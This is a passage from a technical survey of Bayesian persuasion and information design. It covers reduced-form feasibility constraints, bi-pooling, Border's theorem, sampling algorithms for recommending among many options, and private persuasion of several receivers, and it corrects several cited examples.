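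Vohra and colleagues use this example to show how the reduced form simplifies the problem, for any prior, to a maximisation over z₁ alone. They drop z₃ ≤ 2p₃ as redundant, which is correct with equal priors but not in general. At priors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the second inequality becomes z₂ + 3z₃ ≤ 1.4, which allows z₃ = 7/15 (about 0.467) with z₁ = 8/15, but the dropped inequality requires z₃ ≤ 0.4.

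The same construction shows that 0.4 is correct. State 3 has probability 0.2, and a recommendation of action 3 can include at most an equal probability of state 2, for a total of 0.4. The sender reaches this total by recommending action 3 always in state 3 and with probability 2/3 in state 2. The remaining probability is 0.5 on state 1 and 0.1 on state 2, so the mean is about 1.17 and the receiver takes action 1. A sender who values only action 3 would expect 0.467 from the simplified problem but can get no more than 0.4. The error occurs whenever state 3 is less likely than state 2, because the second inequality allows z₃ to exceed 2p₃ only in that case.

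The same example contains a second slip. When Vohra and colleagues eliminate z₂, they drop the term 2z₁ from the lower bound on z₃, which weakens the fourth inequality. With equal priors, the simplified bounds then allow (2/3, 1/3, 0), for which the posterior means could average at most 1.83, although they must average 2. A sender with values (1, 0.5, 0) who relied on these bounds would expect 0.83, while the best feasible choice, (1/2, 1/2, 0), gives her 0.75. Neither slip affects Theorem 3.2.

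### Does the number of constraints grow with the number of states?

Vohra and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.3 that the reduced form takes much less computing time than the obedience formulation. Their worst-case bounds are O(|A|^2.5 L) operations for the reduced form and O(|A||S|(|S| + |A|)^1.5 L) for the obedience formulation, where L is the input size, roughly the number of digits needed to write the problem down. The first bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

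They use an algorithm by Pravin Vaidya that solves a linear program with n variables and m constraints in O(n(n + m)^1.5 L) operations. The reduced form has |A| variables, so the bound follows if it also needs only about |A| constraints. Theorem 3.2 has two constraints for each state, but they argue that most are redundant. If two neighbouring states lie between the same two cutoffs, the same actions have cutoffs above both states and the rest have cutoffs below both.

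The groups are the same, but the inequalities differ because r also appears on its own. Between two cutoffs, the left side of the first inequality rises in a straight line as r increases, while the right side bends upward at every state. The inequality is tightest where the prior probability of states below r matches the frequency of the actions in the lower group, so the state that matters can depend on the frequencies z.

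The clearest case is a uniform prior on [0, 1] with actions 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which put the cutoffs at 1/3 and 2/3. For r up to 1/3, the first inequality is

r z₁ + z₂/3 + 2z₃/3 ≤ (1 + r²)/2.

It is tightest at r = z₁, where it becomes

z₃ ≤ (1 + 2z₁ − 3z₁²)/2, for z₁ up to 1/3.

This is a curve, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes the feasible set. It runs from z₃ = 1/2 at z₁ = 0 to z₃ = 2/3 at z₁ = 1/3. At z₁ = 0.2 it reaches z₃ = 0.64, compared with 0.60 on a straight line between the endpoints. The sender reaches 0.64 by recommending the lowest action in the bottom fifth of states and splitting the remaining states, whose mean is 0.6, into posterior means of 2/3 (with probability 0.64) and 1/3 (with probability 0.16).

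Suppose we divide the interval into n equal parts, with n a multiple of 3, and replace it with n equally likely states, one at the middle of each part. The curve then becomes a chain of n/3 straight edges, and the lowest action has a mirror-image chain. Three states give one edge on each side, as in the example with states 1, 2 and 3, and 300 states give 100. So the number of constraints can grow in proportion to |S|, and the argument for Theorem 3.3 fails.

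It doesn't grow in every problem. With actions 0, 1/2 and 1, the cutoffs are 1/4 and 3/4, and under the uniform prior the constraints z₁ ≤ 1/2 and z₃ ≤ 1/2 define the feasible set. The bound in Theorem 3.3 is plausible for problems like this one, but a designer can't assume it without checking the cutoffs and the prior.

What survives is the saving in variables, |A| instead of |A||S|. The following figures are for ten actions and a thousand states, treating L as the same throughout, as Vohra and colleagues do:

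| Program | Variables | Constraints | Bound, in multiples of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| reduced form, as claimed | 10 | about 10 | 316 |
| reduced form, with two inequalities per state | 10 | about 2,000 | 900,000 |
| obedience formulation, as printed | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 320 million |
| obedience formulation, by Vaidya's formula | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 12 billion |

The last row differs from the third because the printed bound leaves the number of variables out of the term n + m. The reduced form still takes much less computation than either, although its bound now grows with the number of states. Actual running times may be far lower than these worst-case bounds. A solver can start with a few of the inequalities and add others as needed, since one pass through the states finds the inequality that a proposed z violates most.

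We can keep the number of constraints close to |A| if we allow curved ones. Let T(q) be the contribution to the prior mean of the highest states with total probability q. For equally likely states 1, 2 and 3, for instance, T(1/3) = 1 and T(2/3) = 5/3. If mᵢ is the posterior mean after recommendation i, the means are feasible exactly when, for every k,

Σ zᵢmᵢ ≤ T(Σ zᵢ), summing over the actions i ≥ k,

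with equality when the sums include all actions. Since T is concave, this is a convex program in the 2|A| variables zᵢ and zᵢmᵢ. With finitely many states T has a kink at each of them, which is where the extra edges come from.

### The shape of an optimal signal

The sender's expected payoff is the average of u(x), her payoff when the posterior mean is x, over the distribution of posterior means. This average is linear in the distribution, so some optimal distribution is an extreme point of the feasible set, meaning that it isn't a mixture of two other feasible distributions. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, find all the extreme points when the prior is continuous on an interval. In each one, the sender divides the interval into pieces. She reveals the state exactly on some pieces, and on each of the others she tells the receiver which piece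 it is and induces one or two posterior means. They call this bi-pooling.

A piece can contain at most two posterior means. If it contained three, the sender could move a little probability from the middle mean to the outer two, or do the reverse, without changing the average. Both changes are feasible if they are small enough, and the original distribution is halfway between the two results, so it isn't an extreme point. Arieli and colleagues also prove that every bi-pooling distribution is the only optimum for some continuous payoff, so we can't rule out any candidates before knowing the payoff.

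Their main example has a uniform prior on [0, 1] and a sender who gets 0 if the posterior mean is 1/3 or 2/3 and a negative payoff otherwise. Telling the receiver whether the state is above or below some point can't produce these two means. Sending one message for states in (1/12, 7/12) and another for all other states can. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Information Design*, give a random alternative, which sends the message with mean 2/3 in state s with probability s. Both signals give the same distribution of means, so the sender can choose between them on other grounds. For a uniform prior, two means are feasible on an interval of states if they are on either side of its midpoint and no further apart than half its length.

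Chen and colleagues describe a school whose students' grade averages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A better company hires students it expects to average at least 80, and a second company takes those it expects to average from 40 up to 80. The school gets 1 for each student the better company hires, 0.9 for each student the second hires and 0 for the rest. Without grades, everyone goes to the second company and the school gets 0.9 per student. The school's best rule gives an A to averages from 0 to 2.5 and from 77.5 to 100, and a B to everyone else. Students with an A average exactly 80 and those with a B exactly 40, so the school gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925 per student.

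This is optimal because the line 0.8 + 0.0025x is never below the school's payoff at a posterior mean x, and equals it at 40 and 80. Under any grading rule the posterior means average 50, so the school's expected payoff is at most 0.8 + 0.0025 × 50 = 0.925. When the optimal signal reveals some states or uses several pieces, the test replaces the line with a convex function that is straight on each pooled piece. Arieli and colleagues use this test, which Piotr Dworczak and Giorgio Martini developed in 2019.

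The weakest students get an A under this rule, which a school would find hard to defend. If grades must divide the scale into intervals, the school does best with an A from 80 upward and a B below, for a payoff of 0.92. The loss is tiny here, but Chen and colleagues show that it can be much larger. With the same number of messages, the best interval rule always achieves at least half of the unrestricted optimum, or at least two thirds under a uniform prior. Neither bound can be improved.

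The rule uses only two grades and leaves employers exactly at their cutoffs. Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, shows that this is typical when the sender always prefers higher actions. Every posterior mean that leads to an action above the lowest one recommended is at a cutoff, where the receiver is indifferent. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) shows that the sender also needs few messages, because if the receiver has m actions, some optimal distribution has at most m posterior means. Whitmeyer (2019), in *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions*, similarly proves that for a prior on n points, any feasible distribution with more than n means is a mixture of feasible distributions with at most n.

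Zhang mainly asks whether the sender needs commitment if she can be vague but not lie. The school doesn't need it. Each grade is a true statement about the student's average, so the school could gain only by disclosing more about students with a B, and none of them has the average of at least 80 that the better company requires. Commitment would matter if the B range included students whom that company would hire after full disclosure.

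The result of two posterior means per piece applies to one-dimensional states. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) characterises the feasible distributions when the state has several dimensions. In one of its examples, the state has two coordinates, and the unique optimum comes from revealing only their sum. The sender then pools all states with the same sum, but no posterior mean has positive probability.

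### A receiver who already holds a signal

So far the receiver has known only the prior. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (Sorokin, 2026) studies a receiver who has already seen a first signal. The sender adds a message, and the receiver combines the two. The final posterior means must still be less spread out than the states, in the convex order. They must also be at least as spread out as the initial posterior means, since the receiver keeps what he already knows. These two bounds are necessary but not generally sufficient for feasibility, so optimising over every distribution between them can give an infeasible solution.

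Sorokin proves that, when the state has a positive density on an interval, this is correct if and only if the first signal partitions the range of states into intervals and tells the receiver only which interval contains the state. An interval can be a single state, which the receiver then learns exactly. The condition also covers a receiver who knows only the prior, since the whole range is then one interval. For any other first signal, the bounds admit distributions that no message can produce, even if the sender sees the first signal and can base her message on it.

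Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1]. If the receiver knows which half contains it, his initial means are 1/4 and 3/4, and every distribution between the two bounds is feasible. Now suppose the first signal is L for states below 0.4, H for states above 0.6, and L or H with equal probability in between. The initial means are then 0.26 and 0.74.

Final means of 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability satisfy both bounds but cannot be reached. They satisfy the upper bound because revealing which half the state is in would produce them from the prior. They satisfy the lower bound because moving a mean of 0.26 to 1/4 with probability 0.98 and to 3/4 with probability 0.02, and treating 0.74 symmetrically, preserves every initial mean. But a receiver who saw L knows that the state is at most 0.6, so his final mean cannot be 3/4. These receivers would all have to end at 1/4, so their final means would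 average 0.25 instead of 0.26.

A sender who wants the final mean to be at least 3/4 as often as possible can persuade only receivers who saw H. Their average of 0.74 is slightly too low, so she separates out the lowest states among them by revealing when the state is below about 0.43. This gives a frequency of about 0.485, compared with the 0.5 that the two bounds allow.

Strassen's theorem gives one coupling between the initial and final means and another between the final means and the states. The difficulty is that combining them may not reproduce the relationship between initial means and states that the receiver's first signal created. The initial means give only his expectation of the state, not which states he has ruled out.

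A target can be infeasible even when every receiver considers every state possible, as in Sorokin's second example, where initial means are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. The target reveals the lowest and highest quarters of the states and puts the final means for the middle half within 0.0025 of 0.5. But given that the state is in the middle half, a receiver with initial mean x expects it to be 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/4, which ranges from 0.475 to 0.525 across receivers. The target is therefore incompatible with the initial beliefs of nine receivers in ten. A small adjustment doesn't help in general, because every distribution that is within the bounds and close enough to an infeasible target is infeasible too.

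The correct procedure is to solve a separate problem for each first signal, using the receiver's belief after that signal as the prior and applying only the upper bound. For a single receiver this is straightforward, and the sender's payoff is the average over first signals. If the sender can't see the first signal, the problem is harder because the receiver has private information. When the two bounds are exact, they are most useful in problems that don't separate this way, such as auctions, where revenue depends on how all the bids compare.

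Sorokin analyses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder bids his posterior mean, and the seller uses the same disclosure rule for everyone. With two bidders, she should add no information. With three who know nothing beyond the prior, she should reveal valuations in the lowest quarter of the distribution and pool the rest. If the three already know whether their valuations are in the top quarter, she should reveal those in the lowest three eighths, pool those between three eighths and three quarters, and add no information about those in the top quarter. If the bidders' initial signal isn't an interval partition, the same optimisation gives only an upper bound on revenue, and the seller has to check whether she can produce the resulting distribution of bids.

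## Choosing among many independent options

An online retailer that recommends one of many products faces the prosecutor's problem on a much larger scale. With n options of m possible types each, there are mⁿ states. Ten options with twenty types each give about ten trillion states, too many for a computer to list. Dughmi and Xu show that the sender can still find an optimal rule quickly if the types are independent and follow the same distribution, because m probabilities then describe everything she needs.

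### Two short lists

Let q_k be the probability that an option has type k, and let v_k and u_k be the sender's and the receiver's payoffs from an option of that type. The options are interchangeable before anyone looks at them, so the sender loses nothing by treating them alike. For any shuffle of the option labels, applying an optimal rule to the shuffled options and translating its recommendation back gives an obedient rule with the same payoff. The average of these rules over all shuffles treats the options alike, and it is also obedient with the same payoff because the payoff and the obedience constraints are linear in the rule.

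Under the averaged rule, the sender recommends each option with probability 1/n, and two lists are enough to calculate payoffs and check obedience:

- x_k is the joint probability that she recommends a given option and this option has type k;
- y_k is the joint probability that she recommends a given option and another given option has type k.

A given option has type k with probability q_k. Either she recommends this option, or she recommends one of the n − 1 others, so

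x_k + (n − 1)y_k = q_k.

The first list therefore determines the second. The receiver obeys if the recommended option is worth at least as much to him as any other, which means Σ u_k x_k ≥ Σ u_k y_k. Substituting for y_k turns this into

n Σ u_k x_k ≥ Σ u_k q_k.

The left-hand side is his expected payoff from following the recommendations, and the right-hand side is his expected payoff from picking an option blindly. As in the two-action case, he obeys exactly when obeying gives him at least as much as he would get with no information. The sender's payoff is n Σ v_k x_k, so the problem now has m variables. We still need to know which lists x some rule can produce.

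### Border's inequality

For any set S of types, a realisable list satisfies

n Σ x_k ≤ 1 − (1 − Σ q_k)ⁿ,

where both sums run over the types in S. The left-hand side is the probability that the recommended option has a type in S, and the right-hand side is the probability that at least one option does. The sender can't recommend a type that isn't there, so the inequality is necessary. For the set of all types, both sides equal 1, because she always recommends something.

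By Border's theorem, if x satisfies the inequality for every set S, with equality for the set of all types, then some rule produces x. Border proved this for auctions, where x_k/q_k is the interim winning probability of a bidder with type k.

Bidders in an auction may also have different type distributions. The designer then picks a separate set of types for each bidder, and the inequality compares the probability that the winner's type is in his own set with the probability that at least one bidder's type is. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives an example with two bidders, each of whom values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Two candidate lists of winning probabilities are:

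| | bidder 1, value 1 | bidder 1, value 2 | bidder 2, value 1 | bidder 2, value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first list | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| second list | 1/4 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

Both lists award exactly one item on average. At least one bidder has value 2 with probability 3/4, so a bidder with value 2 can win with probability at most 3/4. Under the first list, a bidder with value 2 wins with probability (7/8 + 1/2)/2 = 11/16, which is below this limit, and Roughgarden gives an allocation rule that produces the list. Under the second, the probability is (7/8 + 3/4)/2 = 13/16, which exceeds the limit, so no allocation rule can produce that list.

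We can show that the inequalities are sufficient by treating the problem as one of shipping, like the one for action frequencies. Each combination of types is a warehouse whose stock is the probability of that combination. Each pair of a bidder and a type is a customer whose demand is the probability that the bidder has that type and wins. A warehouse can ship only to the pairs that occur in its combination. Gale's condition requires the total demand of every set of customers to be at most the total stock of the warehouses that can ship to at least one of them. That stock is the probability that at least one pair in the set occurs, so the condition is Border's inequality. Dividing each shipment by the warehouse's stock gives the allocation rule.

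Che, Kim and Mierendorff found this proof in 2013, in the equivalent terms of network flows, and *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) uses it for the repeated sharing of a resource. Unlike in the shipping problem for matching, the routes here have no capacity limits, because obedience is already a separate inequality in x. Lang interprets the same inequalities as limits on what bidders can believe about their own chances.

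### Optimising, then sampling

Border's theorem has one inequality for each non-empty set of types, or more than a million for twenty types. Testing a given x takes only m of them. If the types are ranked by x_k/q_k, the chance of a recommendation given the type, it is enough to check the inequalities for the top type, the top two types, and so on.

This works because the right-hand side of the inequality depends only on the total probability Q of the set. For a given Q, the left-hand side is largest when the set consists of the top-ranked types. As we gradually add these types, the left-hand side rises linearly in Q while we add any one type, and the right-hand side is concave in Q. So if the inequality holds before and after we add a type, it also holds in between.

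The check is a separation test, which either confirms that some rule produces x or finds an inequality that x violates. A solver can therefore again add inequalities only as needed. Dughmi and Xu use the ellipsoid method, a linear-programming algorithm that needs only such a test and runs in time polynomial in n and m.

Once the sender has the optimal x, she needs a signal. Writing it out as a table would take trillions of rows, but she can use a procedure that takes the actual types and draws a recommendation with the right probabilities. Two groups of computer scientists published such procedures for auctions in 2012. In the one by Alaei and colleagues, a token passes from candidate to candidate with probabilities computed in advance, and the last holder wins.

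A procedure that produces the right x may still favour some options over others. This doesn't matter in an auction, but here it may lead the receiver to disobey, since x determines y only for rules that treat the options alike. Dughmi and Xu therefore shuffle the options' labels before running the procedure, then convert the result back to the original labels.

### Two stocks

In Dughmi and Xu's example, an adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor. Each stock is equally likely to have low (L), moderate (M) or high (H) short-term returns, worth 0, 1 + ε and 2 to the investor, where ε is a small positive number. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for type M and 0 for the other types.

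Without information, the investor picks an M stock a third of the time. With full information, he picks an H stock whenever there is one. He therefore picks an M stock only if there is an M and no H, which also happens a third of the time.

The adviser's payoff is 2x_M, and Border's inequality for the set {M} is

2x_M ≤ 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9.

So x_M is at most 5/18, and the adviser can get at most 5/9. To check that she can reach this bound, set x_M = 5/18 and divide the remaining 4/18 equally between L and H:

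| Type | q | x | y | chance of a recommendation, given the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6/18 | 2/18 | 4/18 | 1/3 |
| M | 6/18 | 5/18 | 1/18 | 5/6 |
| H | 6/18 | 2/18 | 4/18 | 1/3 |

The list x also satisfies Border's inequality for every other set. The recommended stock has an expected return of 1 + 5ε/9, compared with 1 + ε/9 for the other stock, so the investor follows the recommendation.

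Equality for {M} in the table means that the adviser must recommend an M stock whenever there is one. If exactly one stock is M, she recommends it, and otherwise she tosses a coin.

The coin toss works only because the investor values a moderate return at slightly more than 1. If he valued it at 0.9, the recommended stock would have an expected return of 0.944 and the other 0.989, so he would switch. In the reduced form, the adviser's payoff depends only on x_M, so she can prevent the switch without lowering her payoff by moving probability from x_L to x_H. She does this by recommending H over L when neither stock is M. The list becomes x = (1/18, 5/18, 3/18), the recommended stock has an expected return of 1.167 and the other 0.767, and her payoff is still 5/9.

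Obedience reduces the adviser's payoff when her interests conflict with the investor's. Suppose she earns a commission of 1 on L stocks and nothing on the others, and the investor's returns from L, M and H stocks are 0, 1 and 3. Border's inequality alone would allow her 5/9 again, but obedience now requires 2(x_M + 3x_H) ≥ 4/3. An H recommendation adds three times as much to the left-hand side as an M recommendation, so she should recommend M only when both stocks are M, which gives x_M = 1/18. Then x_H must be at least 11/54, which leaves 13/54 for x_L and gives her a payoff of 13/27, or about 0.48. When one stock is L and the other is H, she recommends L two thirds of the time.

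### One weight for all states

In the commission example, each type gets the score v_k + λu_k, where λ is the value of slack in the obedience condition. With λ = 1/3, the scores of L, M and H are 1, 1/3 and 1. The adviser recommends the stock with the highest score, and because L and H tie, she can choose how often to recommend each.

We can also use the scores to prove that the rule is optimal, by the same argument as for the greedy rule. No obedient rule can achieve more than the expected highest score minus λ times the investor's payoff without information. The highest score is 1 unless both stocks are M, so its expected value is 25/27. The bound is therefore 25/27 − (1/3)(4/3) = 13/27.

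Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, prove geometrically that one weight is enough in every symmetric problem, including those with correlated types. A problem is symmetric if permuting the options' types never changes the probability of a state. In each state, they plot the options as points, with the two parties' payoffs as coordinates. The optimal rule recommends the option, or mixture of options, where a line touches the upper edge of the plot, and this line has the same slope in every state. Their algorithm is fast whenever it can quickly compute how often such a rule recommends each type. That is possible for identical independent options, for a known set of products in random order, and for products from different distributions in random order.

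Gradwohl and colleagues illustrate the problem with three products in random order. One is worth 1 to the sender and nothing to the receiver, one is worth 1 to the receiver and nothing to the sender, and one is worth nothing to either. Without information, the sender gets 1/3. The relation between x and y needs only symmetry, so the obedience condition is the same as before and requires the receiver to get at least 1/3. The sender can therefore recommend her own product two thirds of the time and the receiver's product the rest of the time, which gives her 2/3. After any recommendation, each product is the receiver's with probability 1/3, so he has no reason to switch. Gradwohl and colleagues state that the optimal rule recommends the sender's product a third of the time and gives her 1/3, which is too low.

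The sender may have fewer messages than options. In a symmetric problem with n options, a sender with k messages can always get at least a share k/n of the best payoff she could get without this limit, and no larger share is guaranteed. With three messages for ten products, she may lose 70 percent of that payoff.

### Signalling about each option separately

The optimal rule compares all the options before recommending one. Dughmi and Xu also give a rule that treats each option separately. The designer drops Border's inequalities and keeps only the obedience condition, the requirement that x adds up to 1/n, and the limits 0 ≤ x_k ≤ q_k. The result is a small linear program whose value is at least the true optimum. She solves it and labels each option independently, marking an option of type k "high" with probability x_k/q_k and "low" otherwise.

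Every option gets the label "high" with probability 1/n, and the receiver prefers a "high" option to a "low" one. Whenever at least one option has this label, the sender's expected payoff equals the value of the small program. This happens with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is 0.75 for two options and 0.65 for ten, and approaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, as n grows. As long as the sender's payoffs are never negative, the labels therefore give her at least 63 percent of the optimum.

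In the adviser's original problem, the solution to the small program sets x_M to its upper limit of 1/3, with 1/12 each for L and H, and the program's value is 2/3. The adviser labels every M stock "high" and each L or H stock "high" with probability 1/4. At least one stock is "high" with probability 3/4, so she gets 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which is 90 percent of the optimal 5/9. Two advisers who each know only one of the stocks could use this scheme without communicating.

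### Options that differ

Obedience is an obstacle to using the same method for options that differ, even though Border's theorem covers bidders with different distributions. A bidder's incentives depend only on his own chance of winning, but a receiver who hears "take option 1" must also consider what this recommendation implies about option 2.

Suppose options A and B are both worth 1 to the receiver for certain, and C is worth 1.8 or 0 with equal probability. Consider two rules:

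- toss a coin between A and B, whatever C is worth;
- recommend A if C is worth 1.8 and B if it is worth 0.

Under both rules, the sender recommends A and B half the time each and never recommends C, whatever C's type. But the receiver follows the recommendation only under the first rule. Under the second, he learns from the recommendation "A" that C is worth 1.8, so he takes C.

A first-order interim rule gives the probability that the sender recommends an option given that option's own type. The two rules in the example have the same first-order probabilities. A second-order interim rule gives the probability that she recommends option i given the type of option j, for every pair i and j. These probabilities differ in the example, where the chance of hearing "A" when C is worth 1.8 is 1/2 under the coin toss and 1 under the other rule. Second-order probabilities determine both parties'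 payoffs and obedience, so they are the right reduced form when options differ. When options are identical, symmetry lets us recover them from the first-order ones, through the equation that links x and y. We can also recover them when there are only two options, since the sender recommends one whenever she doesn't recommend the other.

There are few second-order probabilities, but there is probably no manageable description of which ones are feasible. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's optimal payoff with independent, non-identical options is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from the number of options. With two or three, the full linear program is still reasonably small.

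Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2015), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, explain why such a result rules out a theorem like Border's. Some finite list of linear inequalities always describes the feasible probabilities, so they require more of a Border-like theorem. Each inequality on its list must be short, and a computer must be able to check quickly whether a given inequality is on the list. The list may be exponentially long, as Border's is.

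If such a list exists, a single violated inequality proves that a set of probabilities is infeasible. The ellipsoid method can then find the optimal value with a modest number of feasibility tests. Computing the optimal value would then be far easier than #P-hard problems are believed to be. The polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would therefore have only finitely many levels, which few complexity theorists believe.

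The hard calculation behind these results is computing the Khintchine constant of a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, which is the average absolute value of their sum when each number is given a random sign. For the numbers 3 and 4, the possible sums are 7, 1, −1 and −7, so the constant is 4. With fifty numbers there are about 10¹⁵ patterns of signs, and computing the average exactly is #P-hard.

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a town decides whether to build a bridge that costs nothing. Resident i values it at 0 or aᵢ, with equal probability, and the town wants to raise as much money as possible. The most it can raise on average is half the Khintchine constant. If there are two residents, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 4, the maximum is 2, which the town gets by charging the second resident 4 and building only if she pays. The optimal rule is easy to follow for any number of residents, but calculating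 how much money it raises is hard.

For persuasion, Dughmi and Xu need a longer argument. They construct a problem with n ordinary options, in each of which the sender loses exactly what the receiver gains, and a safe option that gives the sender a tiny gain and the receiver nothing. Any information that helps the receiver choose among the ordinary options hurts the sender, so some optimal rule needs only two messages, one for the safe option and one for some ordinary option. It is #P-hard to test whether two equally likely messages can produce a given list of second-order probabilities, because the set of lists they can produce encodes the Khintchine constant. Dughmi and Xu choose the payoffs to suit the list, so that the sender's optimal payoff determines whether the list belongs to the set.

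Dughmi and Xu prove that maximising an arbitrary linear function of the full second-order probabilities is #P-hard even when the options are identical and each has only two types. Their fast algorithm works because a persuasion objective treats identical options alike, which lets the algorithm use symmetry.

### Rolling dice

The hardness result is about computing the value of the optimal rule, so there could still be a rule that is easy to carry out, like the one for the bridge. A natural candidate is Roger Myerson's 1981 approach to auctions, in which each bidder gets a score that depends only on his own type, and the highest score wins.

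Dughmi and colleagues study a version in which the scores may be random. Each type of each candidate has a die, which is a distribution of scores. The designer rolls the dice that match the actual types and picks the candidate with the highest roll, breaking ties at random. In the commission example, H's die always gives 2, M's always gives 1, and L's gives 3 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. L then beats H with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3, as required.

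For a single winner, they prove that dice can produce every feasible first-order interim rule, even when the candidates differ, and give a fast algorithm for finding the dice. The algorithm looks for sets of types where Border's inequality holds with equality. Whenever a type in such a set is present, the winner must come from the set, so the types in a smallest such set need the highest faces. The algorithm gives one of these types a new top face, with the largest probability that leaves the remaining problem feasible. It then solves that problem, assuming the new face doesn't come up. It finishes after at most M² rounds, where M is the total number of types. They also prove that dice exist when up to k candidates can win, although the proof gives no fast way to find them.

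Since first-order probabilities are enough for persuasion with identical options, some optimal rule for that problem also uses dice. For options that differ, Dughmi and colleagues give a counterexample with three options. The sender gets 100 if the receiver takes A, 1 if he takes B and nothing if he takes C. The receiver's payoffs depend on the types:

| Option | Receiver's payoff (probability) |
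|---|---|
| A | good: 2 (0.5); bad: a ruinous loss (0.5) |
| B | good: 3 (0.99); bad: a ruinous loss (0.01) |
| C | high: 6 (0.5); low: 0 (0.5) |

The receiver takes A only if he is sure that A is good and believes that C is low with probability at least 2/3. The sender should therefore recommend A whenever A is good and C is low, and half the time when A is good and C is high, for a total probability of 3/8. She recommends B whenever A is bad and B is good, which has probability 0.495, and C in all other cases.

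Dughmi and colleagues state that no obedient rule recommends B more often than 0.495. This isn't true of every obedient rule, because the receiver would also obey one that recommends B whenever B is good. But the limit does hold when the sender recommends A as often as possible. Their conclusion is still correct, because she would lose far more by recommending A less often than she would gain by recommending B more often.

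No dice can produce an optimal rule here:

1. A must win whenever A is good and C is low, whatever B's type is, so a good A always rolls higher than B.
2. B therefore never wins when A is good. To reach a frequency of 0.495, it must win whenever A is bad and B is good, so a good B always rolls higher than C.
3. It follows that a good A always rolls higher than C. But the sender can recommend a good A only half the time when C is high, and C must win the other half, which is a contradiction.

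This rules out the simplest kind of scoring rule when the options differ. Another procedure might still quickly draw recommendations from the optimal rule without computing its value.

### Approximate answers

For options that are independent but not identical, Gradwohl and colleagues find rules that guarantee the sender a constant share of the optimum. The guarantee applies when every recommendation must leave the receiver with at least the payoff he would expect from his best option without information. This is the case if he knows exactly what that option is worth, or if he has an equally good outside alternative.

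The method first picks a good subset of options and then recommends one of them. The simple version works even when the sender has few messages. Its guarantee is 37.5 percent for two messages and approaches about 40 percent for many. A more elaborate version comes arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e when there are many messages, and no rule measured against the same simplified linear program can have a better guarantee.

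Dughmi and Xu's approach to the general problem, in which the types may also be correlated, requires only a way to draw random states from the prior. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the sender accepts an error of ε. After learning the actual state, she draws many other states from the prior and shuffles the actual one in with them. She solves the ordinary linear program for this batch, treating its states as equally likely and letting each obedience constraint fail by up to ε. Then she sends the recommendation that the solution gives for the actual state.

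The actual state is a random draw like the others, so it is equally likely to be any member of the batch. Each batch satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the receiver loses at most ε on average by following the recommendation, and the sender's payoff is within ε of the optimum.

The batch size that guarantees this is

(256n²/ε⁴) log(4n/ε).

For ten options and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a batch of about 1.5 billion states. The full program is much smaller if each option has three types, with only 59,049 states. With thirty options of three types each, the batch has about 16 billion states, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ for the full program. The batch size doesn't depend on the number of types, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. Much smaller batches may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

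The sender can't avoid the error in obedience, no matter how many samples she takes. Suppose the receiver loses 0.001 by acting in a common state and gains 1 by acting in a rare one. If the rare state has probability 0.001, he gains slightly on average by always acting, so the sender can recommend action every time. If the rare state never occurs, she can't recommend action at all without violating exact obedience. She needs roughly a thousand samples to distinguish the two cases, and this number grows without bound as the loss and the probability shrink together. Dughmi and Xu prove that, for any c < 1, no fixed number of samples guarantees both exact obedience and a payoff within c of the optimum, even with two actions and two states. Allowing an error of ε removes the difficulty, because a loss of 0.001 no longer matters.

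The sampling rule relies on the receiver to follow a recommendation even when another option is slightly better for him. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) studies a receiver who may take any action close enough to the best. Recommendations are then no longer enough. In one problem with two actions and three states, a sender who uses only recommendations gets at most half of what she could get with other messages. The paper solves the sender's general problem with a linear program whose messages stand for sets of near-best actions. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so the program is practical only when the receiver has few actions. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for problems with few states.

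## Several receivers with private recommendations

A marketer selling one product to n customers also has too many combinations to list, because any of the 2ⁿ sets of customers might buy. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study the simplest version of this problem. Each receiver either adopts the product or doesn't, and his payoff depends only on that choice and on whether the product is good or bad. The sender's payoff depends on who adopts and never falls when another receiver adopts. She gives each receiver a private recommendation.

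### One limit for each receiver

Let γ be the prior probability of the good state. Receiver i gains gᵢ by adopting in the good state and loses lᵢ by adopting in the bad one. If the sender recommends adoption to him with probability yᵢ in the good state and xᵢ in the bad one, he obeys when

γ gᵢ yᵢ ≥ (1 − γ) lᵢ xᵢ.

Nobody else's recommendation appears in this condition. As under the greedy rule, the sender always recommends adoption in the good state, so yᵢ = 1 and the condition becomes

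xᵢ ≤ aᵢ = min{1, γgᵢ/((1 − γ)lᵢ)}.

A receiver who hears "don't adopt" then knows that the state is bad, so he obeys too. Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, call aᵢ the receiver's persuasion level, the highest probability with which the sender can mislead him. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, add that obedience is each receiver's best choice whatever the others do, so the sender can ignore what he expects them to do.

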